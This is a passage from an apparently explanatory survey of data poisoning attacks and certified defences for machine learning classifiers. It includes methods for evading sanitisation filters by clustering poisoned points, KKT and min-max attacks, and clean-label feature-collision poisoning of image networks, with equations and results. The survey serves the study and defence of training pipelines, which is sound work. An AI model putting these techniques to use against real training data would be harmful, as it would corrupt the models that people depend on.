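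$$M \le \min_\theta U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Any $\theta$ gives a valid upper limit, and the defender looks for the lowest.

Suppose all positive examples are at 2, all negative ones are at −2, and the classifier predicts the sign of $wx$. If the filter allows points up to 3 units from their centroid, the worst point with a positive label is at −1, where the hinge loss is $1 + w$. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data,

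$$U(w) = \max(0,\, 1 - 2w) + 0.3\,(1 + w),$$

which is lowest at $w = 0.5$, with a value of 0.45. No attack can raise the average clean loss above that. If the filter allows only 1.5 units, the worst point is at 0.5, a classifier with $w = 2$ fits everything perfectly, and the limit drops to zero.

The limit can overstate the damage. An attacker who adds positive points at −1 does bring the total loss to 0.45, but all of that loss is on the poisoned points. The learner still chooses $w = 0.5$ and classifies every clean example correctly.

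Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the lowest $U(\theta)$ with a method from online learning, which studies learners that receive examples one at a time from a possibly hostile source. In each round, the method finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, records $U(\theta)$, adds the point to a candidate attack, and moves the model slightly in the direction that lowers $U$. After $\epsilon n$ rounds, the lowest recorded $U$ is an upper limit on $M$. The collected points form an actual attack, and the training loss they cause is a lower limit on $M$.

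The gap between the two limits is at most the method's average regret, which is how much more it lost per round than the best fixed model would have. Average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so the two limits are nearly equal when the loss is convex and the data set is large.

The certificate is approximate because it assumes that training and future losses are close, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model. The defender also has to compute it from clean data, which someone under attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for testing a defence at the design stage.

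### Digits, dogs and film reviews

The first experiments gave the defender an "oracle" filter that uses the true centroids, which an attacker cannot shift. On MNIST 1 versus 7 and on Dogfish, the lowest $U$ stayed below 0.1 even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average loss is also a limit on the error rate. The certified limits on error were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish, and the strongest attack the researchers found reached 4% error.

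Gradient attacks like those of 2012 and 2015 did worse than the new attack on these images, apparently because they got stuck at local optima. (Mei and Zhu also told Steinhardt and colleagues that their 2015 claim of convexity, to which the previous section gave a counterexample, was incorrect.)

The filters were much less effective on text. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews described by counts of 89,527 distinct words, poison equal to 3% of the data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against the oracle. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart. The upper limits for text were also far above what the attacks achieved. The calculation of these limits allows fractional word counts, but a real attack must use whole numbers.

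A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that may contain poison. On the digits, this made little difference with up to 5% poison, and the training loss could not exceed 0.12. With 30% poison, the attack raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. The poison shifts a centroid sideways, which rotates the slab and lets the attacker place points far on the wrong side of the other class without the filter removing them.

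The theory is also weaker when the poison helps to define the permitted region. A mixture of two permitted attacks may then not be permitted, so the upper and lower limits need not meet. Part of the calculation also relies on random sampling, so the computed upper limit is an estimate.

### Attacks that stay inside the limits

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies attacks that add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender fits a filter to the mixed data, discards the most unusual 5% of each class, and trains an SVM on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which of five filters the defender will use, so an attack counts as successful only if it works against all of them.

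| Filter | What it discards | How the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Points far from their class centroid | Stays within the limit |
| Slab | Points far from the centroid along the line between centroids | Stays within the limit |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Groups the poison so that the model fits it |
| Subspace | Points outside the few directions that contain most of the variation | Groups the poison so that these directions include it |
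| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Groups the poison so that every point has close neighbours |

With so little poison, the centroids barely move, so the attacker can work out the sphere and slab limits in advance. The other three filters react strongly to a few points in one place, so the attacker evades them by placing the poisoned points close together.

Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poisoned points need not weaken an attack on an SVM or logistic regression. If the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex, an attacker who can produce a model with some number of poisoned points can produce the same model with no more points, placed at just two positions, one per class. In an SVM, a point that violates the margin pulls on the weight vector in proportion to its position, so ten such positive points exert the same total pull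 as ten copies of their average. The average lies in the permitted region because the region is convex, and it violates the margin because all ten points do. Points beyond the margin don't pull at all, so the attacker can drop them.

The theorem may require fractional copies. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* points out that the theorem therefore doesn't justify using only two positions when the attacker must add a fixed whole number of points with each label. A defender could also delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can get around that by adding a little random noise to each copy.

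Koh and colleagues used these ideas to build three attacks. The influence attack uses gradient ascent, like the 2012 attack, but it moves only two points and returns them to the permitted region after each step. It estimates the model's response with influence functions, which the section on neural networks explains.

The KKT attack first chooses a "decoy", a model with a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean data, and then looks for poison that makes the learner produce it. This is machine teaching with the decoy as the target model. To find decoys, the attacker trains on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of some test examples. Once the decoy $\theta^*$ is fixed, the inner training problem disappears, because the KKT conditions become an equation in the poison alone:

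$$g + \lambda\theta^* - \epsilon_+ x_+ + \epsilon_- x_- = 0.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the average clean loss at the decoy, $x_+$ and $x_-$ are the two poisoned positions, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison at each. Both positions must violate the decoy's margin or lie on its edge. For a given split between positive and negative poison, finding the closest approximation to a solution is a convex problem, so the attacker tries several splits and decoys.

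The 2017 attack can choose points that the learner never fits, as in the example above. These points do little harm, and the loss filter easily catches them. The min-max attack improves on it by accepting only points that have a low loss under a decoy. On the Enron spam data, an enhanced version of the 2017 attack raised the error to only 10.0% against the loss filter, while the min-max attack raised it to 23.7% against every filter.

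| Attack | Enron error (2.9% without poison) | IMDB error (11.9% without poison) | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

These are the error rates under whichever filter worked best. None of the older attacks tested got past the filters. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish only from 1% to 8% and had almost no effect on the digits, which is consistent with the 2017 certificates. The sphere filter was essential, and the slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points, but the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters added nothing.

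Stronger regularisation, which Barreno and colleagues had suggested as a defence in 2006, generally made the attacks more damaging when the defender used the sphere filter. A heavily penalised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well. But stronger regularisation also makes the loss filter more effective, because it tends to raise the poison's loss. When the attacker guessed the defender's training method wrongly, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, though the attacks still worked against the other four filters. This was true both when the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss and when the defender trained with a single quick pass over the data.

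Part of the problem is that the hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified points can count for far more than their number. A learner that directly minimised the number of training errors would avoid this. Even if the best clean model misclassified every poisoned point, a model that beat it on the mixed data could make at most that many extra errors on the clean data. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data could then add at most 3 percentage points to the clean training error. But minimising errors directly is computationally hard in general, and a bounded, non-convex substitute would give the attacker local optima to exploit.

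Koh and colleagues also doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. For many natural distributions, including the bell curve, an attacker can skew the averages with points that each look plausible, even if the defender has a perfect model of genuine data.

### How many points does a given model require?

The KKT attack requires the number of poisoned points to be specified in advance and can fail to reach its decoy. The attack in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) adds points one at a time. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the training set so far, finds the point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model, and adds it.

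If the loss is convex and the penalty suitable, the resulting models provably converge to any target that the learner could have learned from some data set. The proof again uses regret. After $T$ points, the largest remaining difference in loss is at most of order $\log T / T$. According to the abstract, the distance between the models shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Targets that fit the clean data well are easier to reach.

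The paper also gives a minimum number of points for any attacker who can only add data. The learner will produce the target $\theta_p$ only if no rival model $\theta$ has a lower total loss. Without the penalty terms, this means that

$$\text{number of poisoned points} \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)\,]}$$

for every rival, where $L$ is the total loss on the clean data. If the target is 100 behind a rival on the clean data, and no poisoned point can make up more than 4, the attacker needs at least 25 points. Each intermediate model from the attack can serve as a rival, so the attack computes a minimum as it runs.

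| Data (linear SVM) | Result of the attack | Points added | Share of clean data | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.5% of one group misclassified | 1,866 | 12% | 1,667 |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 5.4% error | 1,737 | 13% | 874 |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 9.8% error | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 |
| Dogfish | 10.2% error | 32 | 1.8% | 15 |
| Dogfish | 28.3% error | 169 | 9.4% | 83 |

Adult is a data set for predicting people's incomes, and the attacker wanted the SVM to classify one group of low earners as high earners. The attack used close to the fewest points possible for the model it produced, since any attack would need at least 1,667 points to produce that model. It left 0.5% of the group correctly classified, while the KKT attack left 15.4% with the same number of points. On the other data sets, a more efficient attack may exist. The minimum also applies only to the model the attack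 produced, and another model with the same error rate might need fewer points.

The 2020 experiments used no filter. A filter should make this attack harder, because excluding extreme points limits how much each poisoned point can contribute and so raises the minimum number of poisoned points the attack needs.

### Data that resist poisoning

An attacker can bring Dogfish to about 10% error with 32 points, while the same error on the digits took thousands. The three properties that Suya and colleagues identified in 2023 (class separation, spread and the reach of the permitted poison) help explain such differences, and one can see why from $U(\theta)$. Inserting the clean classifier $\theta_c$ for $\theta$ gives, for the hinge loss,

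$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L(\theta_c) + \epsilon\,(1 + \text{Size}),$$

where $L(\theta_c)$ is now the average clean loss and Size is the extent of the permitted region along the weight vector, multiplied by that vector's length. Well-separated classes with little spread keep the clean loss low, and a small region limits what each poisoned point can add.

The researchers also found the exact optimal attack for a simplified one-dimensional case with two bell-shaped classes. The attack places mislabeled points at both ends of the permitted range. Enough of these points make the classifier reverse direction and swap the two classes, while fewer only shift the boundary.

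They also measured the three properties on the benchmarks used in their 3% attacks on an undefended linear SVM, described in the section on the 2012 attack.

| Data | Rise in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 versus 9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 versus 9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
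| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The figure of about 9 points given earlier for Dogfish comes from the paper's text. Adult is hard to poison in this sense even though the SVM misclassifies 21.5% of it before any poisoning. The ratios for Adult use only the examples that the clean classifier gets right, because the ratios for the whole data set don't track the rise in error. But Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues could flip the predictions for a whole group in Adult with poison equal to 12% of the data, so a data set that resists small indiscriminate attacks can still be vulnerable to larger ones aimed at a subgroup.

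The table shows a correlation across a handful of data sets. In a preliminary test on the digits 1 and 7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed also gradually changed the vulnerability, which is some evidence that the factors cause it.

This account may also explain why filters help, but often not enough. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised the ratio of separation to region size from 0.01 to 0.11, but left the ratio of separation to spread at about 1.18. With the filters, the attack raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without them. A filter can shrink the permitted region, but it can't do much about classes that overlap. Reducing the overlap requires better features, which Suya and colleagues suggest taking from a neural network trained on clean data.

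### A filter built for one attack

Koh and colleagues concluded that defenders should test filters against attackers who know about them. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, from 2025, doesn't do this. Beta Poisoning avoids the bilevel problem by blending real examples of one class into a very typical member of that class and giving the result the other class's label, so the poison forms a tight cluster near the centre of the class it was blended from. One of the four proposed filters flags points unusually close to their neighbours, the reverse of the nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues defeated. Another flags points too close to the centroid of the class they aren't labelled as.

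On two standard tasks, telling handwritten 4s from 6s and photographs of aeroplanes from those of ships, both filters flagged every poisoned point and no genuine ones. A third filter did nearly as well. Almost half the digits flagged by the fourth, which compares the labels of nearer and more distant neighbours, were genuine.

These scores probably overstate how well the filters would work in practice. The researchers chose each filter's settings to maximise its accuracy on data where they knew which points were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know. They also used a poison rate of 20%. By default, the closeness filter averages the distance to the nearest 10% of the data set, so at that rate all of a poisoned point's neighbours can be poisoned too. At the 3% that Koh and colleagues allowed, at least 70% of those neighbours would be genuine, and the cluster might not stand out. The paper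 leaves attacks designed to evade the filters, and tests against other kinds of poisoning, to future work.

Other defences offer guarantees that don't depend on recognising the poison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, average the predictions of classifiers trained on random parts of the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) leaves the training procedure unchanged and computes exactly whether an attack within a given budget can succeed.

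## Computing the worst possible attack exactly

Gradient attacks like those of 2012 and 2015 can stop at a local optimum, so the damage they do is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) compared two local searches against a model that predicts house prices. The older search inserted poisoned points in batches, without accounting for later batches. The new one inserted all the points at the start, then improved each batch in turn. With 8% poison, the new search produced up to 7.8% more squared error than the old one. Testing the model with only the older search would therefore have underestimated the possible damage, and the new search can't rule out an even stronger attack.

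### Bounds from both sides

Global optimisation bounds the worst case from below and above. Any attack already found gives a primal bound, because the worst case must be at least that bad. A dual bound is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack within the budget. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds as a share of the primal bound, and a gap of zero proves that the attack found is the worst possible. In one experiment described below, on data about forged banknotes, the best attack found raised the model's total loss on clean data to 210.0 and the solver's dual bound was 248.6, which leaves a gap of 18.4%.

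The 2017 minimax certificate was also a dual bound, but it bounded the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, while the methods in this section bound the harm to the clean data or to the test predictions.

Solvers get dual bounds from relaxations, which loosen some constraints to make the problem easy. The attacker can do at least as well in the loosened problem, so its best value is a valid ceiling. In poisoning problems, the hard constraints are mostly products of two unknowns, such as a weight and a feature of a poisoned point. If $u$ and $v$ each lie between 0 and 1, the standard relaxation of $w = uv$, named after McCormick, replaces the curved surface with four flat ones:

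$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge u + v - 1, \qquad w \le u, \qquad w \le v.$$

At $u = v = 0.5$ the product is 0.25, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 0.5. If the solver splits the range of $u$ at 0.5 and relaxes each half separately, only 0.25 remains possible at that point. The solver keeps splitting ranges this way and discards every piece whose ceiling is below the best attack found so far. This method, branch and bound, reaches the optimum in principle, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. In Guedes-Ayala and colleagues' problem, which includes categorical features such as a house's neighbourhood, the commercial solver Gurobi found the optimum only for a toy version with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type.

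### Logistic regression with one convex inequality

In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (November 2026) rewrite the attacker's problem so that a solver has fewer difficult constraints to relax. The attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and chooses each point's features between 0 and 1 to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data. The learner adds a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w \rVert^2$.

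Like Mei and Zhu in 2015, they replace training with its optimality conditions. Write $z_i = -y_i\, w \cdot x_i$, which is positive when the model gets example $i$ wrong. The loss on the example is $\phi(z_i) = \log(1 + e^{z_i})$, a function called softplus. Its slope $a_i = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At the optimum,

$$2\lambda w = \sum_i a_i\, y_i x_i,$$

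where the sum covers both clean and poisoned points. The trouble is the S-shaped curve that links each $a_i$ to its $z_i$. It isn't convex, and there is one such equation for every training example.

The researchers get rid of all these equations with the convex conjugate of softplus, $\phi^*(a) = a \log a + (1-a)\log(1-a)$. For any $z$ and any $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi(z) + \phi^*(a) - az \ge 0,$$

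and the left side is zero only if $a$ is the correct slope at $z$. At $z = 0$, for example, the correct slope is 0.5 and gives exactly zero, while $a = 0.8$ gives 0.19. The left side therefore measures how wrong a proposed slope is. Taking the inner product of the optimality condition with $w$ shows that the $a_i z_i$ add up to $-2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the total error over all examples is

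$$\sum_i \big[\phi(z_i) + \phi^*(a_i)\big] + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

None of the terms can be negative, so requiring this total to be at most zero forces each one to be zero. A single convex inequality can therefore replace all the S-shaped equations. The same identities make the attacker's objective concave, which makes it easier to maximise.

One difficulty remains in the optimality condition, where the unknown slope $a_k$ of a poisoned point multiplies its unknown features $x_k$. The researchers treat the product $h_k = a_k x_k$ as the unknown instead, which makes the condition linear, and recover the features at the end by dividing by $a_k$. The only non-convex constraints left are

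$$a_k z_k = -y_k\, w \cdot h_k,$$

one for each poisoned point. For the largest data set, with 69 poisoned points and 58 features (including a constant for the offset), that still means about 4,000 products to relax.

A McCormick relaxation needs a finite range for each unknown, and narrower ranges give better ceilings. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of $\log 2$ on every example, and the trained model can't do worse overall. The researchers use this and the convexity of the loss to derive $\lVert w \rVert < \sqrt{N \log 2 / 2\lambda}$, where $N$ counts all training examples. The same argument gives a ceiling of just under $N \log 2$ on the clean loss without running a solver. Solving some small convex problems beforehand considerably narrows the ranges for the weights and the clean examples, but barely narrows those for the poisoned points, whose slopes can still be almost anything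 between 0 and 1.

#### Eight data sets

Moreira Costa and colleagues measured the damage and the gaps in separate experiments. For the damage, they ran a local solver from five random starts on each of five random splits of the data, with poison equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean training data. For the gaps, they ran the open-source solver SCIP on one split with a limit of one hour per problem. The table compares their formulation with a direct one that keeps the S-shaped equations, and shows the smaller gap when results differ between sets of variable ranges.

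| Data | Accuracy lost, 5% poison (points) | Accuracy lost, 20% poison (points) | Gap, direct (5% poison) | Gap, convex (5% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (tumours) | 1.4 | 9.9 | 227% | 62% |
| Smarket (share prices) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| fgl (glass fragments) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 39% | 9.0% |
| College | 14.4 | 18.5 | 66% | 23% |
| OJ (orange juice brands) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 55% | 20% |
| Banknote | 13.2 | 28.7 | 43% | 18% |
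| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 46% | 18% |
| Spambase | 26.0 | 26.7 | 10% | 6.0% |

The attacks took under a second on average on every data set except Spambase, where they took between 8 and 68 seconds. The model for Smarket, which predicts whether the stock market will rise or fall, was right only 51% of the time before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose.

None of the 128 global runs closed the gap. Across all budgets, the convex formulation left gaps of 4.2% to 78.3%, and the direct formulation never beat the simple ceiling of about $N \log 2$, even after an hour. So the gaps on Smarket are small because the clean model is already so close to guessing that the simple ceiling is nearly tight, not because the solver did well. The convex formulation also helps only with proving bounds, not with finding attacks. With the tighter ranges, the direct formulation found an attack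 in all 32 cases, and the convex one in only 24.

A gap in loss can also leave much more uncertainty about accuracy. A misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so dividing a ceiling on the total loss by $\log 2$ gives a ceiling on the number of mistakes. On Spambase with 5% poison, the loss ceiling of 967 would allow about 1,395 mistakes, more than the 1,380 clean training examples. The 6% gap means the attack is close to the worst for the loss, but it gives no guarantee about accuracy.

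The ceilings apply only to attackers who use the prescribed labels, half positive and half negative. The tighter ranges are also only as accurate as the solver that computed them, and SCIP required the slopes to stay a tiny distance from 0 and 1, which slightly restricts the problem.

### Following every step of training

Many learners stop after a fixed number of gradient steps, before reaching an optimum. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (February 2026) write the changes to the data, every training step and the final test as a single mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, here mostly restricted to 0 or 1.

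Take a classifier with two weights, both starting at zero, and three positive examples at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. One gradient step of size 1 on the total hinge loss adds up the examples, so the weights become $(1.5, 1.5)$, and a test point at $(1, 1)$ gets a score of 3. Now suppose the attacker may flip one label. With a switch $s_i$ for each example, the score becomes

$$3 - 2(s_1 + s_2 + s_3), \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 \le 1.$$

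The lowest possible score is 1, so no allowed attack can change the prediction.

Later steps are harder. Whether an example still has any loss depends on the current weights, which depend on the earlier changes, so the program needs another switch for each example at each step. It also contains products of unknown weights and unknown data. Each test point also needs a switch to record whether the model gets it right.

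A certification method is sound if everything it certifies as safe is safe, and complete if it certifies everything that is safe. Solving the full program to optimality is both sound and complete. If the solver runs out of time, the best attack found is still a real attack and the dual bound is still a sound certificate, but the method may fail to certify some safe predictions.

The program can represent neural networks, but the experiments used only a single linear layer. The datasets were also small: 80 flowers from the Iris collection, 320 diabetes patients, and 100 points in two interlocking half-moons. On the diabetes data, the solver found the provably worst way to disrupt training by changing up to 50 labels by at most 0.5 each. The attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. On the half-moons, the solver could prove within an hour which label flips were worst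 only for budgets of up to five flips. For larger budgets, it still gave an upper bound on the damage.

The label-flipping result is less impressive than it may sound, because a small budget leaves few enough combinations to try them all. There are 3.9 million ways to flip four labels out of 100, and the paper's own search procedure, which retrains many models at once on a graphics processor, can check every one. The program is more useful when the changes are continuous, as in the diabetes attack, because the possible changes can't all be listed.

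The certificates assume a fixed random seed. The model must start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order, with each poisoned example in the place of the one it replaces. The certificates also assume that the attacker knows all of this, which favors the attacker. But the guarantee covers only training with that seed, so a defender who retrains with a different one needs a new certificate.

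### Looser bounds for larger models

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives up completeness for speed. Its main method tracks a range for each weight that contains every value an allowed attack could produce, and updates the ranges at each training step. Training this way usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

In the three-example problem above, flipping $(1, 0)$ lowers the first weight the most, from 1.5 to −0.5. Flipping $(0, 1)$ does the same to the second weight. The ranges allow both weights to be −0.5 at once, although that would take two flips. The method therefore computes a lowest score of −1 for the test point instead of 1, and can't certify a prediction that is in fact safe.

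Such errors accumulate during training because each update subtracts a range of possible slopes from a range of possible weights, which can never narrow the weights' range. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) therefore solves each training step exactly and keeps only the ranges of the weights between steps. Sosnin and colleagues compared several such compromises on 128 half-moon points, with a ten-parameter SVM, 14 training steps and one possible label flip. The width in the table is the sum of the ranges of all ten parameters.

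| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges only | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, whole training run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving the whole training run at once gave a tighter bound and was much faster than solving it in five-step windows, probably because the later windows start from weights that are already uncertain. This wouldn't hold for larger problems, where the full program soon becomes too big to solve.

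The ranges work better with large batches, because a fixed number of poisoned examples has less influence on each step. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small image network on retinal scans, then retrained its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed a condition that was new to the model. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong.

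On handwritten digits, the method computed its guarantees against label flips in a few seconds. Another defence, which trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data, took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested. The ranges that take little compute also work poorly when there are many classes, so the researchers first had to compress each digit image to 32 numbers.

Certificates like these depend on several limits on the attacker, such as how many examples it can alter and by how much. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes every combination of these limits under which a prediction is safe, instead of the largest safe value of one limit.

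### How many labels decide one prediction?

In the November 2025 paper introduced in the section on the 2012 attack, Gupta and colleagues ask how many training labels someone must change to make a linear classifier give a chosen answer on one test point. They require the classifier to fit all the labels perfectly after the changes, so the answer is the smallest number of mistakes on the original labels made by any linear classifier that gives the test point the desired label. Finding this number means solving a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per training example, which solvers can do only for small data sets.

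For larger data sets, the researchers split the data to get a lower bound, as described earlier. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train an ordinary classifier, and count its mistakes on the original data. Over 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for telling handwritten 4s from 0s, to just under a third, for loan applications. The average lower bound was below one label on 11 of the 15, probably because a small part of the data is often easy to fit without changing any labels, whatever the desired label for the test point. On census data, the lower bound was zero for most test points but above 500 labels for one in twenty.

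The paper suggests that people could use the method to contest decisions. Someone refused a loan could look up the few labels that, if changed, would have reversed the outcome and check whether they are correct.

The count can mislead in both directions as a measure of security. For the digits, the attack required changing only about 11 labels on average. But when the researchers made those changes and trained new classifiers, the test point got the desired label only 17% of the time, because training usually produced a different classifier from the one that fits the altered data.

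The count can also be far too high, because it includes every mistake that a linear classifier would make on the clean data. An ordinary SVM or logistic regression tolerates such mistakes, so an attacker may need far fewer flips. On a set of film-review sentences, the average upper bound was 1,758 labels out of 6,920. An earlier method that uses the victim's model and loss function flipped only 67 labels on average, and retraining on the altered labels gave the test point the desired label 61% of the time.

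## Attacks on neural networks, where the optimality conditions fail

The gradient attacks on SVMs and regressions replaced training with the equation that holds at its optimum. In the notation of the 2015 framework, the model's response to a change in the data is $-(\partial F/\partial\theta)^{-1}\,\partial F/\partial D'$, where $F$ is the slope of the learner's objective. For a learner without constraints, $\partial F/\partial\theta$ is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives, and the attacker has to invert it. This step fails for neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of adjustable weights.

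A network with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how. Suppose it predicts $uvx$ and trains on a single example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, with the loss $(uv-1)^2/2$. Every pair of weights with $uv = 1$ fits perfectly, so the attacker can't tell from $F = 0$ which model the victim will get, because that depends on where training starts. At $u = v = 1$, all four entries of the Hessian are 1, so it has no inverse. If training stops early at $u = v = 0.5$, $F$ isn't even zero, and one of the Hessian's eigenvalues is −0.25, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. Large networks are also a problem because the time needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of weights.

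### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, kept the old formula and repaired the Hessian. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or had slightly different features. For a training image $z$ with pixels $x$, among $n$ examples, the effect on the loss at a test image $z_t$ is about

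$$\frac{\partial L(z_t)}{\partial x} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

From right to left, the factors give how the pixels change the image's loss gradient with respect to the weights, how the weights change in response, and how that changes the test loss. The damping term $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. In the two-weight example stopped at 0.5, any $\lambda$ above 0.25 is large enough. With damping, however, the answer applies to a convex approximation of the loss around the current weights. Koh and Liang also avoided computing the inverse by solving for the product they needed with repeated multiplications by the Hessian, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

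"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested its influence estimates on a small network with 2,616 weights that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual effects of removal had a correlation of 0.86.

Koh and Liang attacked a much easier victim. They took Inception v3, an existing image network, froze every layer except the last, and trained the last to tell dogs from fish on 900 images of each. The frozen layers turn an image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer is a logistic regression on them. The training problem was therefore convex, and Koh and Liang point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to those of 2012 and 2015, but here the attacker computes the slope through a deep network, back to the pixels.

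Each attack targeted a single test image, left every training label unchanged, and changed each pixel by less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The changes were invisible, but they moved the altered image's features about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class. Saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase such small changes, so the attacker would have to supply the pixel values in a higher-precision format.

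Defenders have since adopted influence functions too. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), the defender trains a text summariser on data that may contain poison, then ranks the training pairs by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents. A second filter then examines the content of the top 20%.

### Feature collisions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, left the training problem out of the calculation altogether. They also introduced the term "clean-label attack". Their attacker takes a target image $t$ and a base image $b$ from the class that the target should end up in, and computes the poison

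$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ gives an image's features. The second term keeps the poison looking like the base image, for example a dog, so that people label it as one. The first gives it nearly the same features as the target, say a particular fish. When the last layer learns to call the poison a dog, it calls the fish a dog as well.

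On the same dogs and fish, with the same frozen layers, adding one poisoned image worked for each of the 1,099 test images. Test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack still worked every time when each pixel could change by at most 2 steps out of 255, a change that an ordinary image file can store. But there were more weights in the last layer (2,048) than training images (1,801), so the layer could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't possible in general.

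A single poison failed when all the layers could change. The researchers took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and trained it for ten more passes over the data plus a poisoned frog. Its early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target aeroplane's stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. The researchers then used 50 poisons made from different base images, each blended with a copy of the target at 30% opacity. With these, the network classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It classified aeroplanes as frogs in 53% of trials when the targets were chosen at random, and in 70% when they were the 50 aeroplanes it had classified with the least confidence.

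Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Chen Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tries to relax this requirement by surrounding the target with several poisons, so that its features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. This is meant to keep the target among the poisons even in a network the attacker has never seen.

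### Going back through the training steps

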